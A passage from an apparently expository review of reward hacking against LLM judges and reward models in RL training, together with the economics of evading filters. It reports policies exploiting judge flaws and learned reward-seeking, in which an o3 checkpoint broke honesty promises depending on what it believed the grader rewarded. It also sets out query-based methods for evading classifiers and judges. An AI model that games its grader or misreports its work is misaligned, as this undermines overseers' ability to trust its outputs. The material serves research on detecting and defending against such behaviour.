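For the first pattern, the product is 256 × 0.0216 × 0.61, or about 3.4. The second pattern fooled the judge more reliably, but the policy produced it less than a fifth as often. The policy began exploiting the first pattern at step 50, though someone who had tested only the judge would have expected it to exploit the second.

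Lyu and colleagues had to plant these patterns because only 19 of their policy's 174,760 answers to the candidate problems followed any of the 14 patterns in the study. The policy was a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with worthless ones that followed the patterns. In the main runs, each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three starting policies, so a pattern that easily fooled the judge could be rare in one policy and common in another.

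Across 36 training runs with seven judges, the policy exploited the judge in 12. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of those runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2.

The 12 runs came from three starting policies, so they are less independent than 12 runs from separate policies would be. Six further runs, including the one in the table, each had its own starting policy and only two planted patterns. Lyu and colleagues chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern and one of its two factors predicted the other. They recorded their predictions before training, and the prediction based on exposure was correct in all six runs.

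Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation begins. Their fitted curve is close to

first step of exploitation ≈ 280 / exposure

This makes sense if the policy has to collect a few hundred undeserved rewards before a pattern takes hold. In the main runs, it had collected between 234 and 804. For the pair in the table, the curve predicts that the pattern starts around step 80, with a likely range of 43 to 151.

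Without planting, exposure would have been below 0.03 even against a judge that accepted all 14 patterns. The curve would then put the first exploitation at around step 10,000, but these runs lasted 300 steps. That estimate is far outside the data, and a policy may stop producing a rare pattern long before the pattern has earned enough rewards. Still, a flaw that does no harm in a short run may matter in a much longer one. Planting also isn't always necessary, since it was an ordinary training run that collapsed and led Zhao and colleagues to build their hardened judge.

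*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a very similar rule for how behaviours spread during language model training. A behaviour grows in proportion to its frequency times its average advantage, which is how much better answers that show it score than other answers to the same prompt. The developers compared predictions of this kind with the results of 318 training runs, then used the predictions to design filters and reward changes against unwanted habits, such as answers built from templates.

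### Why easy problems protected the judge

The Beam rule uses advantage where Lyu and colleagues use the false-positive rate, and the difference matters on easy problems. They saw exploitation only on hard problems, which the policy had originally solved once or twice in eight tries. They saw none on problems it had solved five to seven times, even where a pattern's exposure was as high as 9.4.

If the judge accepts a share *q* of the eight answers to a problem, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

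√(7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*))

Early in training, the more vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 65% of answers to easy ones. The formula therefore gives an accepted answer an advantage of about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. An exploit that works on a hard problem gets a large boost because it is often the only success in its group. On an easy problem, a successful exploit gets a smaller boost because several correct answers also succeed, and a failed exploit is penalized more because most of the group succeeded.

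A pattern therefore spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's average answer. Honest answers also won in the guarding game described earlier, on problems the policy could already solve. The hard and easy problems in this experiment also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. An operator can't safely rely on easy problems anyway, because a policy probably has less to learn from them.

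One judge, xVerify, a half-billion-parameter model built only to check answers, survived all six of its runs, including three on hard problems. It accepted each planted pattern on at most 0.4% of problems. Even a pattern that made up 4% of the policy's answers would have had an exposure of only about 0.04. So a judge without large flaws can survive a run of this length. But the test covered only 14 known patterns, and Master-RM also looked almost immune to ten known responses until other researchers searched for new ones.

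xVerify's accuracy on ordinary answers, 98.5%, doesn't explain why it survived. The judge from the opening section, which accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems, was almost as accurate, and the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model from which its developers had made that judge was only 93.3% accurate, but it accepted the brace on just 13% of problems, and the policy exploited it in one run out of three. Training a model to grade better had also made it easier to exploit.

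### Blocking one pattern

Lyu and colleagues next simulated a patch. In four runs, they added a rule that rejected one pattern regardless of the judge's verdict, and kept everything else the same as in an earlier run.

Two of the runs blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, which is the obvious fix after testing the judge alone. The block didn't change which pattern the policy exploited first. In the other two runs, described in the opening section, blocking the first exploit only led the policy to a substitute.

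In one of those two runs, the substitute was the pattern with the next-highest exposure, as predicted. In the other, the policy instead exploited the pattern ranked third by exposure. The judge in that run accepted the expected pattern 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary answers, so the pattern offered almost no advantage.

The policy may switch exploits even when nobody blocks the first one. In the run from the table, claiming a proof without showing the working began to spread at step 70, and by step 300 it had replaced claiming advanced methods. The second exploit was too rare to take over at the start. Once the first exploit filled most of each group, the judge accepted the average answer about 61% of the time, so the second, which it accepted 90% of the time, had a clear advantage. In another run with the same two exploits, the policy had stopped producing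 the second by that point, so the first remained dominant.

A later pattern took over in this way in 6 of the 22 runs with exploitation, counting the patched runs and the runs with two patterns. Each time, it had a higher false-positive rate than the pattern it replaced. If an operator fixed only the flaw with the highest exposure, the policy could therefore move to a flaw that works even better.

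### Retraining the reward model

A rule that blocks one string is a very narrow fix. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) retrained the reward model and then trained a policy against the new version. This is the most direct test so far of whether hardening a judge only shifts reward hacking elsewhere.

In the main task, counselling, the policy (a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model) read a conversation with a patient and wrote the counsellor's next reply. The reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. Nothing was planted in the policy. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 512 replies per step.

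Baldo and colleagues used MindEval to measure quality independently of the reward model. In this test, one language model plays a patient and another rates the whole conversation from 1 to 6. They compared ordinary training with a method they call Dynalize, which adds penalties as training proceeds.

| Reward during training | Best MindEval score | MindEval score at step 200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
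|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Reward model with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |

When the policy was trained with the reward model alone, its reward kept rising while quality fell from 3.69 to 3.37. The policy trained with penalties ended with a lower reward but better replies. A second task, writing short stories, gave the same result. Quality measured outside the reward model fell from 58.9 to 54.8 out of 100 with the reward model alone, and from 62.1 to 60.5 with penalties.

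The language model that rated the counselling conversations had also written the penalties, so its ratings could have favoured Dynalize. Two other models rated the same conversations, and their scores for ordinary training fell similarly, from 3.85 to 3.54 and from 3.90 to 3.36. All three raters are LLM judges, so they could make the same mistakes, but the policy never trained on their scores.

Some of the changes were easy to see. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. By the end of the story-writing run, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Habits also spread to the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning that named the prompts' source, an online forum, rose from 1% to 59%.

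The reward model may not have favoured each of these habits directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a policy small enough that its behaviour could be calculated exactly. The experimenters rewarded only the quality of its actions but made another trait more common among good actions, and that trait spread too. A word like "galactic" could spread this way if it often appeared in the kind of story the reward model preferred.

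#### About 15,000 corrective pairs

Dynalize produces a list of behaviours that the policy has exploited, along with replies that show them. Baldo and colleagues used these replies to build about 15,000 pairs, without new human labels. In each pair, the preferred reply showed none of the listed behaviours and the rejected reply showed at least one. They added the pairs to the reward model's original training data, which had roughly 30,000 examples, and trained a new reward model.

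The new model was as accurate as the old one on ordinary comparisons, at 78.6% against 78.5%. When a policy was trained on it alone, outside quality again rose and then declined while the reward kept climbing. A second run, with penalties, produced 15 exploited behaviours, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the original 20.

That fits displacement, but the two lists overlap more than this description suggests. At least five of the second list's 15 entries repeat behaviour from the first. Asking several questions at once appears on both under the same name, and other repeated entries concern restating the patient's words and explaining the clinical reasons for a suggestion. Retraining had apparently not fixed those weaknesses. Other entries seem new, such as ending a conversation with a one-word reply or asking how an exercise felt before the patient had tried it.

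The way the pairs were built may have contributed. Each preferred reply had to score in the top quarter according to the old reward model, so the new model learned partly from the old one's scores, including any flaws in them that had not yet been identified. Still, Bukharin and colleagues' hardened reward model let policies keep improving for longer, so retraining can at least delay the decline.

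Baldo and colleagues don't report how often the old behaviours occurred under the new reward model, so it's unclear how much of the reward hacking had shifted to new behaviours. They also retrained the reward model only once, for one task. Further retraining might have left the policy with less to exploit, or the reward hacking might have shifted again.

In another experiment, the policy wrote up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient, so the reward model could detect when the policy repeated itself. Quality still rose and then fell.

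#### Penalties that change during training

Dynalize hardens the reward during the run instead of between runs. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies, looks for bad habits among those that the reward model preferred, and may propose one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every reply against the current list. The policy's reward becomes

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

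A penalty of 0.5 is fairly mild. In reward models of this type, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is logistic(*score of A* − *score of B*). A lead of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 62%, so a reply with a bad habit can still outscore one without it if the rest of the reply scores high enough. The most common habits did persist at a low rate until the end.

The method also reacts only after a habit has begun to spread. Replies beginning with "Okay" increased just as they did in ordinary training until a penalty specifically targeted them.

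New exploits kept turning up. In the counselling run, Dynalize added ten penalties in the first 87 steps and another ten by step 187. Many of the later penalties concerned rarer habits that disappeared within a few steps, so the number of penalties overstates how much reward hacking remained. The quality score ended only 0.12 below its peak, which suggests something close to a tolerable stalemate for as long as the penalties kept changing.

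The story-writing run also seems to have gone through a small cycle. Dynalize drops a penalty once no reply in a step triggers it. It added a penalty for excessive length at step 25, later dropped it, and had to add a similar one at step 45.

### A hundred rounds of patches

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou et al., 2026) followed a contest between exploits and patches for much longer. Its policy looks for profitable strategies under simulated regulations, such as an airline's ticket rules or the law on drug patents. A separate language model translates each strategy into actions and works out the result. After each round, the system writes a new rule against every loophole the policy just exploited. All these rules go into the policy's next prompt, and a strategy that breaks one earns nothing.

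Five of the simulations ran for 100 rounds. Most reached their highest score early, but the policy kept finding loopholes until the end. Later strategies often used the same trick as earlier ones while complying with the wording of the patch. In the drug-patent and credit-card simulations, for example, the patches blocked particular ways of earning points but left the basic mechanism in place.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the process doesn't converge. However, the cumulative number of loopholes can only grow, and many of the later strategies earned low scores. The reward also kept the search going artificially by ranking strategies against others in the same group, so the best of a poor group still earned a high reward. A spammer in the same position would eventually spend more on new tricks than they earned. The results therefore show that new loopholes kept appearing for 100 rounds,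 but not that they stayed equally harmful.

The patches in these simulations were written rules, which may be easier to satisfy literally than a retrained judge. But an LLM judge with a written rubric works in much the same way, and an operator who adds a line to the rubric after each exploit does roughly what this system did.

Training made the policy better at finding loopholes. For 32 of the simulations, Liu and colleagues took real regulations and removed the amendments that legislators, courts or companies had later added to close loopholes. The trained policy rediscovered 61% of those loopholes, while a model that was given a growing list of patches but whose weights stayed fixed found 43%. Multiplying the penalties for bad outcomes by as much as 20 delayed the first successful exploit but had little effect on how many exploits the policy eventually found.

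### Policies that learn what their grader wants

The exposure account assumes that a policy must produce an exploit by chance before training can reinforce it, but a more capable policy might work out what the judge is likely to accept. Researchers call this reward-seeking, which *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes from reward hacking. The agent in the boat-racing game hacked its reward without any concept of reward. A coding model seeks reward without hacking it if it considers cheating on a test but solves the task honestly because it decides the grader would notice.

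Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a policy that optimizes for its grader's approval and one that optimizes for doing the task behave identically whenever the grader is right. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told them apart by changing what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while the developer's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. If the copies' behavior then differs in the direction of what each was told the grader rewards, those beliefs are influencing the model.

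They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference in points |
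|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Late in the run, the model's honesty depended almost entirely on what it had learned about the grader. Its tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during the run across 14 coding evaluations, though more clearly in some than in others. The model's preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other.

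Højmark and colleagues put these claims in training documents rather than in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a preference stated there as a test. In the early version, both sets of documents made the model more honest, probably because they kept mentioning honesty, so the difference between the two copies is more informative than either percentage alone.

Repairing a judge can stop a reward-seeking policy from using an exploit but leave it reward-seeking. Once the judge rejects the exploit, using it no longer earns reward, so the policy will probably stop, and the judge's false-positive rate falls. But the policy is still optimizing for whatever the judge accepts, so it may look for another flaw or behave differently when it predicts that its output won't be judged. More training against a correct judge may not remove this tendency, because good behaviour earns full reward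 whether or not the policy is reward-seeking.

A model that learns to exploit one judge may also become better at attacking the next. Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the reward-hacking version's by 86.

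### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that training on a wider range of tasks could also favour reward-seeking, although developers usually hope that variety will stop a policy from relying on narrow tricks. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates, divided equally among its tasks. A trick that works on only one task can be reinforced up to 100 times if there are 10 tasks, but at most once if there are 1,000. Thinking about what the grader rewards can help on every task, so training can reinforce it up to 1,000 times in both cases.

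The advantage of the general strategy therefore grows with the number of tasks. In the toy model, even a policy that rarely reasons about reward at first can end up doing so most of the time if training is varied enough. This depends on reinforcement carrying over between tasks. If a policy had to learn to think about its grader separately for each task, variety would give that habit no advantage. Honestly trying to do what the user asked is also a general strategy, so it benefits from variety in the same way wherever the graders reward it.

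*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a broader theory, which divides the change in how common a trait is among the training pressures that caused it. The researchers checked this breakdown on several models and training methods. The theory predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

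The o3 results are consistent with that prediction but don't test it, because the experiment compared stages of a single run rather than runs with more and less varied training. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in much more than the variety of their training, so the two results can't show which difference mattered.

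## What attack and defence cost

A simple inequality captures Wittel and Wu's point about when a stronger attack is worth the effort. Suppose that each success is worth *g* to an attacker, that each use of an exploit costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and that finding the exploit costs *F*. If the attacker can use it *N* times before it stops working, the attack pays when

*Npg* > *F* + *Nc*

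The attacker therefore breaks even after *F*/(*pg* − *c*) uses. If an average use costs more than it brings in, the attacker never breaks even. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game faced a simpler choice, because finding a disguise was free and only changing each message had a cost.

The defender's bill is

*nk* + *mℓ* + *R* + *hew*

The operator checks *n* items at *k* each, buys *m* fresh labels at *ℓ* each and spends *R* on retraining. The last term is the harm to honest people. The judge wrongly rejects a share *e* of the *h* honest items, and each rejection costs *w*. The operator has to pay for every check on every item, while an attacker's search is a one-time expense.

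### How many tests a cheap disguise takes

*F* depends largely on how often the attacker has to query the filter or judge. Lowd and Meek used this number to measure a classifier's resistance in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), a companion to their paper on good words. Their attacker starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and can test whether any other message is blocked.

Let *xᵃ* be the message the spammer would most like to send. Sending a different message *x* costs

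*a*(*x*) = Σ *aᵢ*|*xᵢ* − *xᵢᵃ*|

Here *xᵢ* is the value of feature *i*, such as whether a word is present, and *aᵢ* is how much it hurts the spammer to change that feature. Removing the product's name would hurt more than removing most other words. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest *a*(*x*) among the messages the filter accepts. A type of filter is easy to attack if an attacker can always find a message with close to the minimal cost, using a number of tests that grows only polynomially with the number of features.

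Lowd and Meek proved that linear filters, such as naive Bayes and maximum entropy, offer little resistance in two cases. In the first, every feature can take any numerical value. The attacker starts with a blocked message and changes its features one at a time to match an accepted message, until the verdict changes. This identifies a feature that matters and a point close to the threshold. From there, the attacker measures how far each other feature must move to change the verdict, which reveals the relative weights. The lowest-cost disguise changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. The attacker can get within any chosen margin of the minimum cost, such as 1%, but a smaller margin takes more tests.

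In the second case, each word is either present or absent, and every change counts equally. The attacker starts from the accepted message and undoes its differences from *xᵃ* one by one, keeping each reversal if the filter still accepts the message. The attacker also tries replacing two changes with a single different one. When neither step works any more, the message contains at most twice as many changes as the minimum needed to get past the filter. The attacker can do this without knowing whether a particular word can ever affect the verdict. Working that out is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the number of words grows.

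Lowd and Meek tried the second method on their two Hotmail filters, with 1,000 runs for each filter and word list.

| Words available to the spammer | Filter | Median words changed | Median cost, as a multiple of the minimum | Median test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
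| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |

No disguise was more than 1.5 times the minimum size. The table leaves out the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the method could not start because no change to the message's text altered the verdict. Using the shorter word list cut the number of tests by about 90% and added only 2 words to the median disguise against one filter and 11 against the other.

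Some classifiers resist this kind of search. If a filter accepts only two messages and the attacker knows the one less useful to them, finding the other takes a lucky guess or an exhaustive search. But such a filter would block nearly all legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek's guarantees don't cover LLM judges, which aren't linear, but the style-editing program described earlier needed only 25 queries per answer.

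The good-word attacks produce a reusable word list. A quick search for any good words took about 3,100 test messages against the naive Bayes filter and 4,300 against the maximum entropy filter. A thorough search for the best words took about 62,000 and 69,000, respectively. Lowd and Meek thought that even 100,000 tests would be reasonable for a spammer who then got 10 million emails past the filter, but that 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. A search of 69,000 tests works out to 0.007 tests per email for 10 million emails, or 69 per account for 1,000 accounts.

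The same calculation shows when the thorough search is worthwhile. Against the maximum entropy filter, it took about 65,000 more tests than the quick search and saved 11 words per message. Over 1,000 messages, that is almost six extra tests for every word saved. The defender also affects how many messages a spammer can send, because the word list may stop working once the filter is retrained.

### What a spam campaign earned

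In spring 2008, computer scientists infiltrated Storm, a network of infected computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its emails to point to harmless copies of the advertised websites. In one campaign for an online pharmacy, Storm sent 347.6 million of these emails in 26 days. Mail servers accepted about 24% of them. The copied site got 10,522 visits, and 28 visitors tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million emails sent.

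Those orders would have brought in $2,731.88, which is about $7.90 per million emails. Spam-for-hire companies charged about $80 per million at the time, so anyone paying that price would have lost money. The researchers inferred that Storm's owners were probably advertising for themselves, with a small team of programmers as their main expense. The researchers also estimated the whole network's pharmacy revenue at about $7,000 a day.

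At Storm's rate, 10 million emails earn $79 and 1,000 earn less than a cent. The longest good-word search takes 69,000 test messages, which cost $5.50 to send at $80 per million, so it could be profitable for the larger mailing but not the smaller one. This comparison leaves out the labour of running the search. It also understates what a successful attack would earn, because filters and mail servers stopped most of Storm's messages. The researchers warned against applying their figures to other spam, and prices have surely changed since 2008.

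Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. The ratio is about 100 to 1, even though the cost is for the United States alone and the revenue is global. In the working-paper version, Reiley and Rao (2012) put the ratio at about three times that of car theft. They also noted that large companies can prevent spam more cheaply per user, which helped concentrate email among a few providers. Defence can therefore be very expensive even when the error rate settles at a tolerable level.

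### Pressure on payments

Spam earned so little per message that a modest increase in costs could make many campaigns unprofitable. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the part of the spam business that sellers would find hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses advertised in spam between August and October 2010, traced the sellers of drugs, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software, and placed more than 100 orders.

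Most of what sellers needed to advertise through spam and fill orders was cheap. A domain name cost less than $1 in bulk, and a thousand infected computers cost between $5 and $200, depending on where they were. One company had registered almost 40% of the domains, but spammers could easily move to another. But just three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised. Opening a new merchant account took days or weeks, and intermediaries that offered accounts faster held back some of the seller's money in case of problems. Over the next four months, many sellers changed banks, but Levchenko and colleagues saw only one bank that they hadn't seen before.

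They suggested that American card issuers refuse certain payments to banks on a blacklist. A few undercover purchases would be enough to update the list, which would take less time than opening a new account. They called this "a rare asymmetry favoring the anti-spam community". *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million* quotes a passage in which Rao and Reiley also recommended legal action against payment processing. They thought it could make many campaigns unprofitable even if sending cost only $20 to $50 per million emails.

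Brand owners and card networks soon tried something similar. In November 2011, a large software company began filing complaints about the accounts that took payments for pirated copies. Researchers were regularly making test purchases from the sellers, and many of these now failed. Three of the four banks that had originally handled the payments disappeared from the records, although one of them was caught up in an unrelated banking crisis. The sellers tried eleven other banks.

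The sellers' payment processors adapted too. Investigators need to make a test purchase to identify the account for a complaint. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes the systems that processors built to reject these purchases while letting real orders through. The systems combined ordinary fraud detection with shared blacklists of suspected investigators. This is another contest over classification, but now the sellers have to classify, and they lose customers when they mistake real orders for test purchases.

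Customers may not follow a seller to a new payment method. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) studied the leaked database of a service that flooded websites with traffic for a fee. After researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, the service turned to Bitcoin, but customers who had used regulated payments were unlikely to switch.

A better filter lowers *p*, but a spammer may be able to raise it again by rewording the message. Losing a bank account lowers *g* for all of the spammer's messages at once, however many get through. Pressure on payments can therefore work where better filtering doesn't, but it requires someone who controls the payments. Goodman and colleagues report that schemes to charge for sending email were hard to introduce because they needed wide adoption before they could work. Economic measures were much more successful at stopping people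 from sending spam through Hotmail, where one company controlled the accounts. A leaderboard or conference has similar control over its entrants.

### A worked example for judges

Li, Xu and colleagues report the overhead of their defences in extra model calls, not in money, so the costs below are based on an assumed price of $0.002 per call to an LLM judge. At that price, a search with 5,000 queries costs $10, and one extra check on each of a million answers costs $2,000. Lowd and Meek's searches for good words would have cost between $6 and $138.

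The operator pays 200 times as much as the attacker here, but that ratio doesn't determine whether the attack is profitable. Suppose a website pays $0.10 for each answer that its judge accepts. An attacker uses 5,000 queries to find an exploit, then submits worthless answers that cost $0.01 each to prepare and that the judge accepts half the time. Each submission earns an average of $0.04 after preparation costs, and the attacker recovers the cost of the queries after 250 submissions. The table shows what happens when one condition changes.

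| Assumed condition | Total search cost | Average gain per use | Profit after 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $10 | $0.04 | $30 |
| Operator changes the judge after every 100 uses, and each change requires a new search | $100 | $0.04 | −$60 |
| Limit of 100 test queries per account, with new accounts at $2 each | $110 | $0.04 | −$70 |
| Extra check halves the success rate | $10 | $0.015 | $5 |
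| Audit of 0.5% of answers, with a $5 penalty if caught | $10 | $0.015 | $5 |
| Audit of 2% of answers, with a $5 penalty if caught | $10 | −$0.06 | −$70 |

With 1,000 uses, the attacker can spend up to $40 on the search without losing money. A query limit therefore makes the attack unprofitable once it forces the attacker to open more than 15 accounts. The extra check makes 1,000 uses unprofitable only if the success rate falls below 20%. Below 10%, the attack loses money however often the attacker repeats it.

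With a penalty *L* and a probability *d* of being caught, the average gain per use becomes

*pg* − *c* − *dL*

With a penalty of *L* = $5, auditing 0.8% of answers brings this to zero. If a human audit costs $1, auditing that share of a million answers costs $8,000, four times as much as the extra check. Raising the penalty to $20 lowers the necessary share to 0.2% and the cost to $2,000. But the operator can collect $20 only from someone who has that much to lose on the site. Holding back earnings for a few weeks would help, as payment intermediaries did with their riskier merchants.

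The extra check's wrongful rejections may also cost more than its calls. In Li, Xu and colleagues' tests, a second language model that looked for attacks rejected a third of honest answers, though the share varied widely between translation tasks. At that rate, if 950,000 of the million answers are honest, the check would wrongly reject about 317,000. At $0.10 each, honest contributors would lose almost $32,000, about 16 times what the operator spends on calls.

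Reuse matters much less when a single success is valuable. If acceptance is worth $1,000 to an author with one paper, spending $10 on queries is worthwhile if it raises the chance of acceptance by more than one percentage point. Query limits would have to be very strict to deter this author, so a penalty is probably more effective. An attack that raises the chance of a $5,000 benefit by 10 percentage points is worth $500. A 1% chance of losing something worth $50,000 cancels that gain, so ICML's threat to reject every paper by an offending author could deter attacks even if ICML rarely caught anyone.

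### Whose costs each defence raises

Hiding the judge raises *F*, because the attacker has to query it through the operator or practise on a substitute. It raises *F* less when attacks developed on a substitute also work on the hidden judge, as they did on AlpacaEval. Switching between judges lowers *N* if each switch makes the old exploit useless, but if the operator returns to an earlier judge, attackers can reuse their old exploits against it without a new search. Both measures also hurt honest entrants, who can't check why they got a low score or compare scores from different months.

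Limiting feedback to a verdict raises *F* less than one might expect, since Lowd and Meek's attacks needed only the verdict. Giving wrong verdicts at random is also a poor trade for the operator. If a filter reverses 10% of its verdicts, an attacker who sends every test five times and takes the majority verdict will be misled less than 1% of the time. The 4,300-query search grows to about 21,500 queries, or $43 at the assumed price, while the operator accepts a 10% error rate on everyone's mail. Lowd and Meek also considered adding more errors near the threshold, but the attacker could then infer from inconsistent answers that the threshold was close.

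Panels of judges lower *p* and raise the operator's bill in proportion to their size. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the success rates of an attack in Maloyan's tests imply about 1.4 attempts per success against a single weak judge, and 2.5, 3.7 and 5.2 against panels of three, five and seven. At $0.002 a call, a panel of seven adds $12,000 to the cost of grading a million answers. It also makes each success almost four times as expensive for the attacker, which will stop one with a thin profit margin but not an author who needs only one acceptance. The increase would probably be smaller for an attacker who searched for attacks against the whole panel.

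Changes to the prompt need almost no extra computation, but they gave little protection in RobustJudge. One of them, adapted from the StruQ method, puts instructions and answers in separate fields and removes certain reserved markers from the answers. It needed no extra calls and preserved 84% of the judge's normal scoring, but it lowered attack success by only 6 points on average. Filters for improbable text need extra passes through a language model and also harm honest answers. No defence in the test was best on all three of robustness, treatment of honest answers and computation.

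Human audits of a random sample differ because the attacker can't lower *d* by finding text that fools the judge. Submitting more text only gives the attacker more chances to be caught. Audits also produce fresh labels, so part of what the defender spends on them replaces *mℓ*. They work best when a person can easily recognise a cheat, such as a constant text or an empty answer. A subtle error in a long proof may take an expert hours to find, and a reworded abstract may leave no evidence of cheating.

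An operator can sometimes check an outcome instead of the text, for example by running a program or passing a proof to a proof checker. If the check is sound, the attacker has to do the actual task, and *c* rises to the full cost of doing it. Clear standards of correctness seem to help even when a language model is the judge. In tests by Li, Xu and colleagues, averaged over three attacks and four judges, the judges failed to choose the better answer 69.6% of the time on text summaries, but 28% to 31% of the time on logic, maths and factual questions. On maths, though, the rate ranged from 7% for one judge to 60% for another, so a clear standard doesn't protect a judge that can't apply it. An outcome check also covers only what it measures, so a program can pass a weak set of tests without working correctly.

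### Why a policy in training searches almost for free

When a policy is the attacker, the operator pays for both the attack and the defence. Training already requires the policy to produce answers and the judge to grade them, so searching for exploits adds almost nothing to the cost. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the judge graded 76,800 answers per run, more than the longest good-word search took on average. At $0.002 a call, this would cost about $154, whether or not the policy found an exploit. In the run where the policy began to exploit the judge at step 50, the judge had graded 12,800 answers by then, which would cost about $26.

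With *F* and *c* both close to zero, the outcome depends on the comparison from the guarding game, in which an exploit spreads if it earns more reward than the policy's usual answers. Charging for queries doesn't change that comparison, and neither does limiting them, unless the operator also shortens the training run. A larger panel helps only if it rejects the exploit more often. The operator pays for every added judge, so a panel of seven would raise the cost of that run from $154 to about $1,075.

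Rare but severe penalties work well against people, but they are also weaker here because training scores each answer relative to its group. If an audit catches one answer in a group of eight and the other seven earn equal rewards, the caught answer gets an advantage of about −2.5 whether the penalty is 10 or 1,000, because a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation it is divided by. By the earlier estimate, an exploit that escapes the audit on a hard problem gets about +1.9. If the operator audits 1% of answers, training therefore reinforces about 99 such exploits for every one it penalizes. Auditing could still work if the operator used its findings to repair the judge or the reward for all later answers, as Dynalize does with its penalties, instead of only penalizing the answers it caught.
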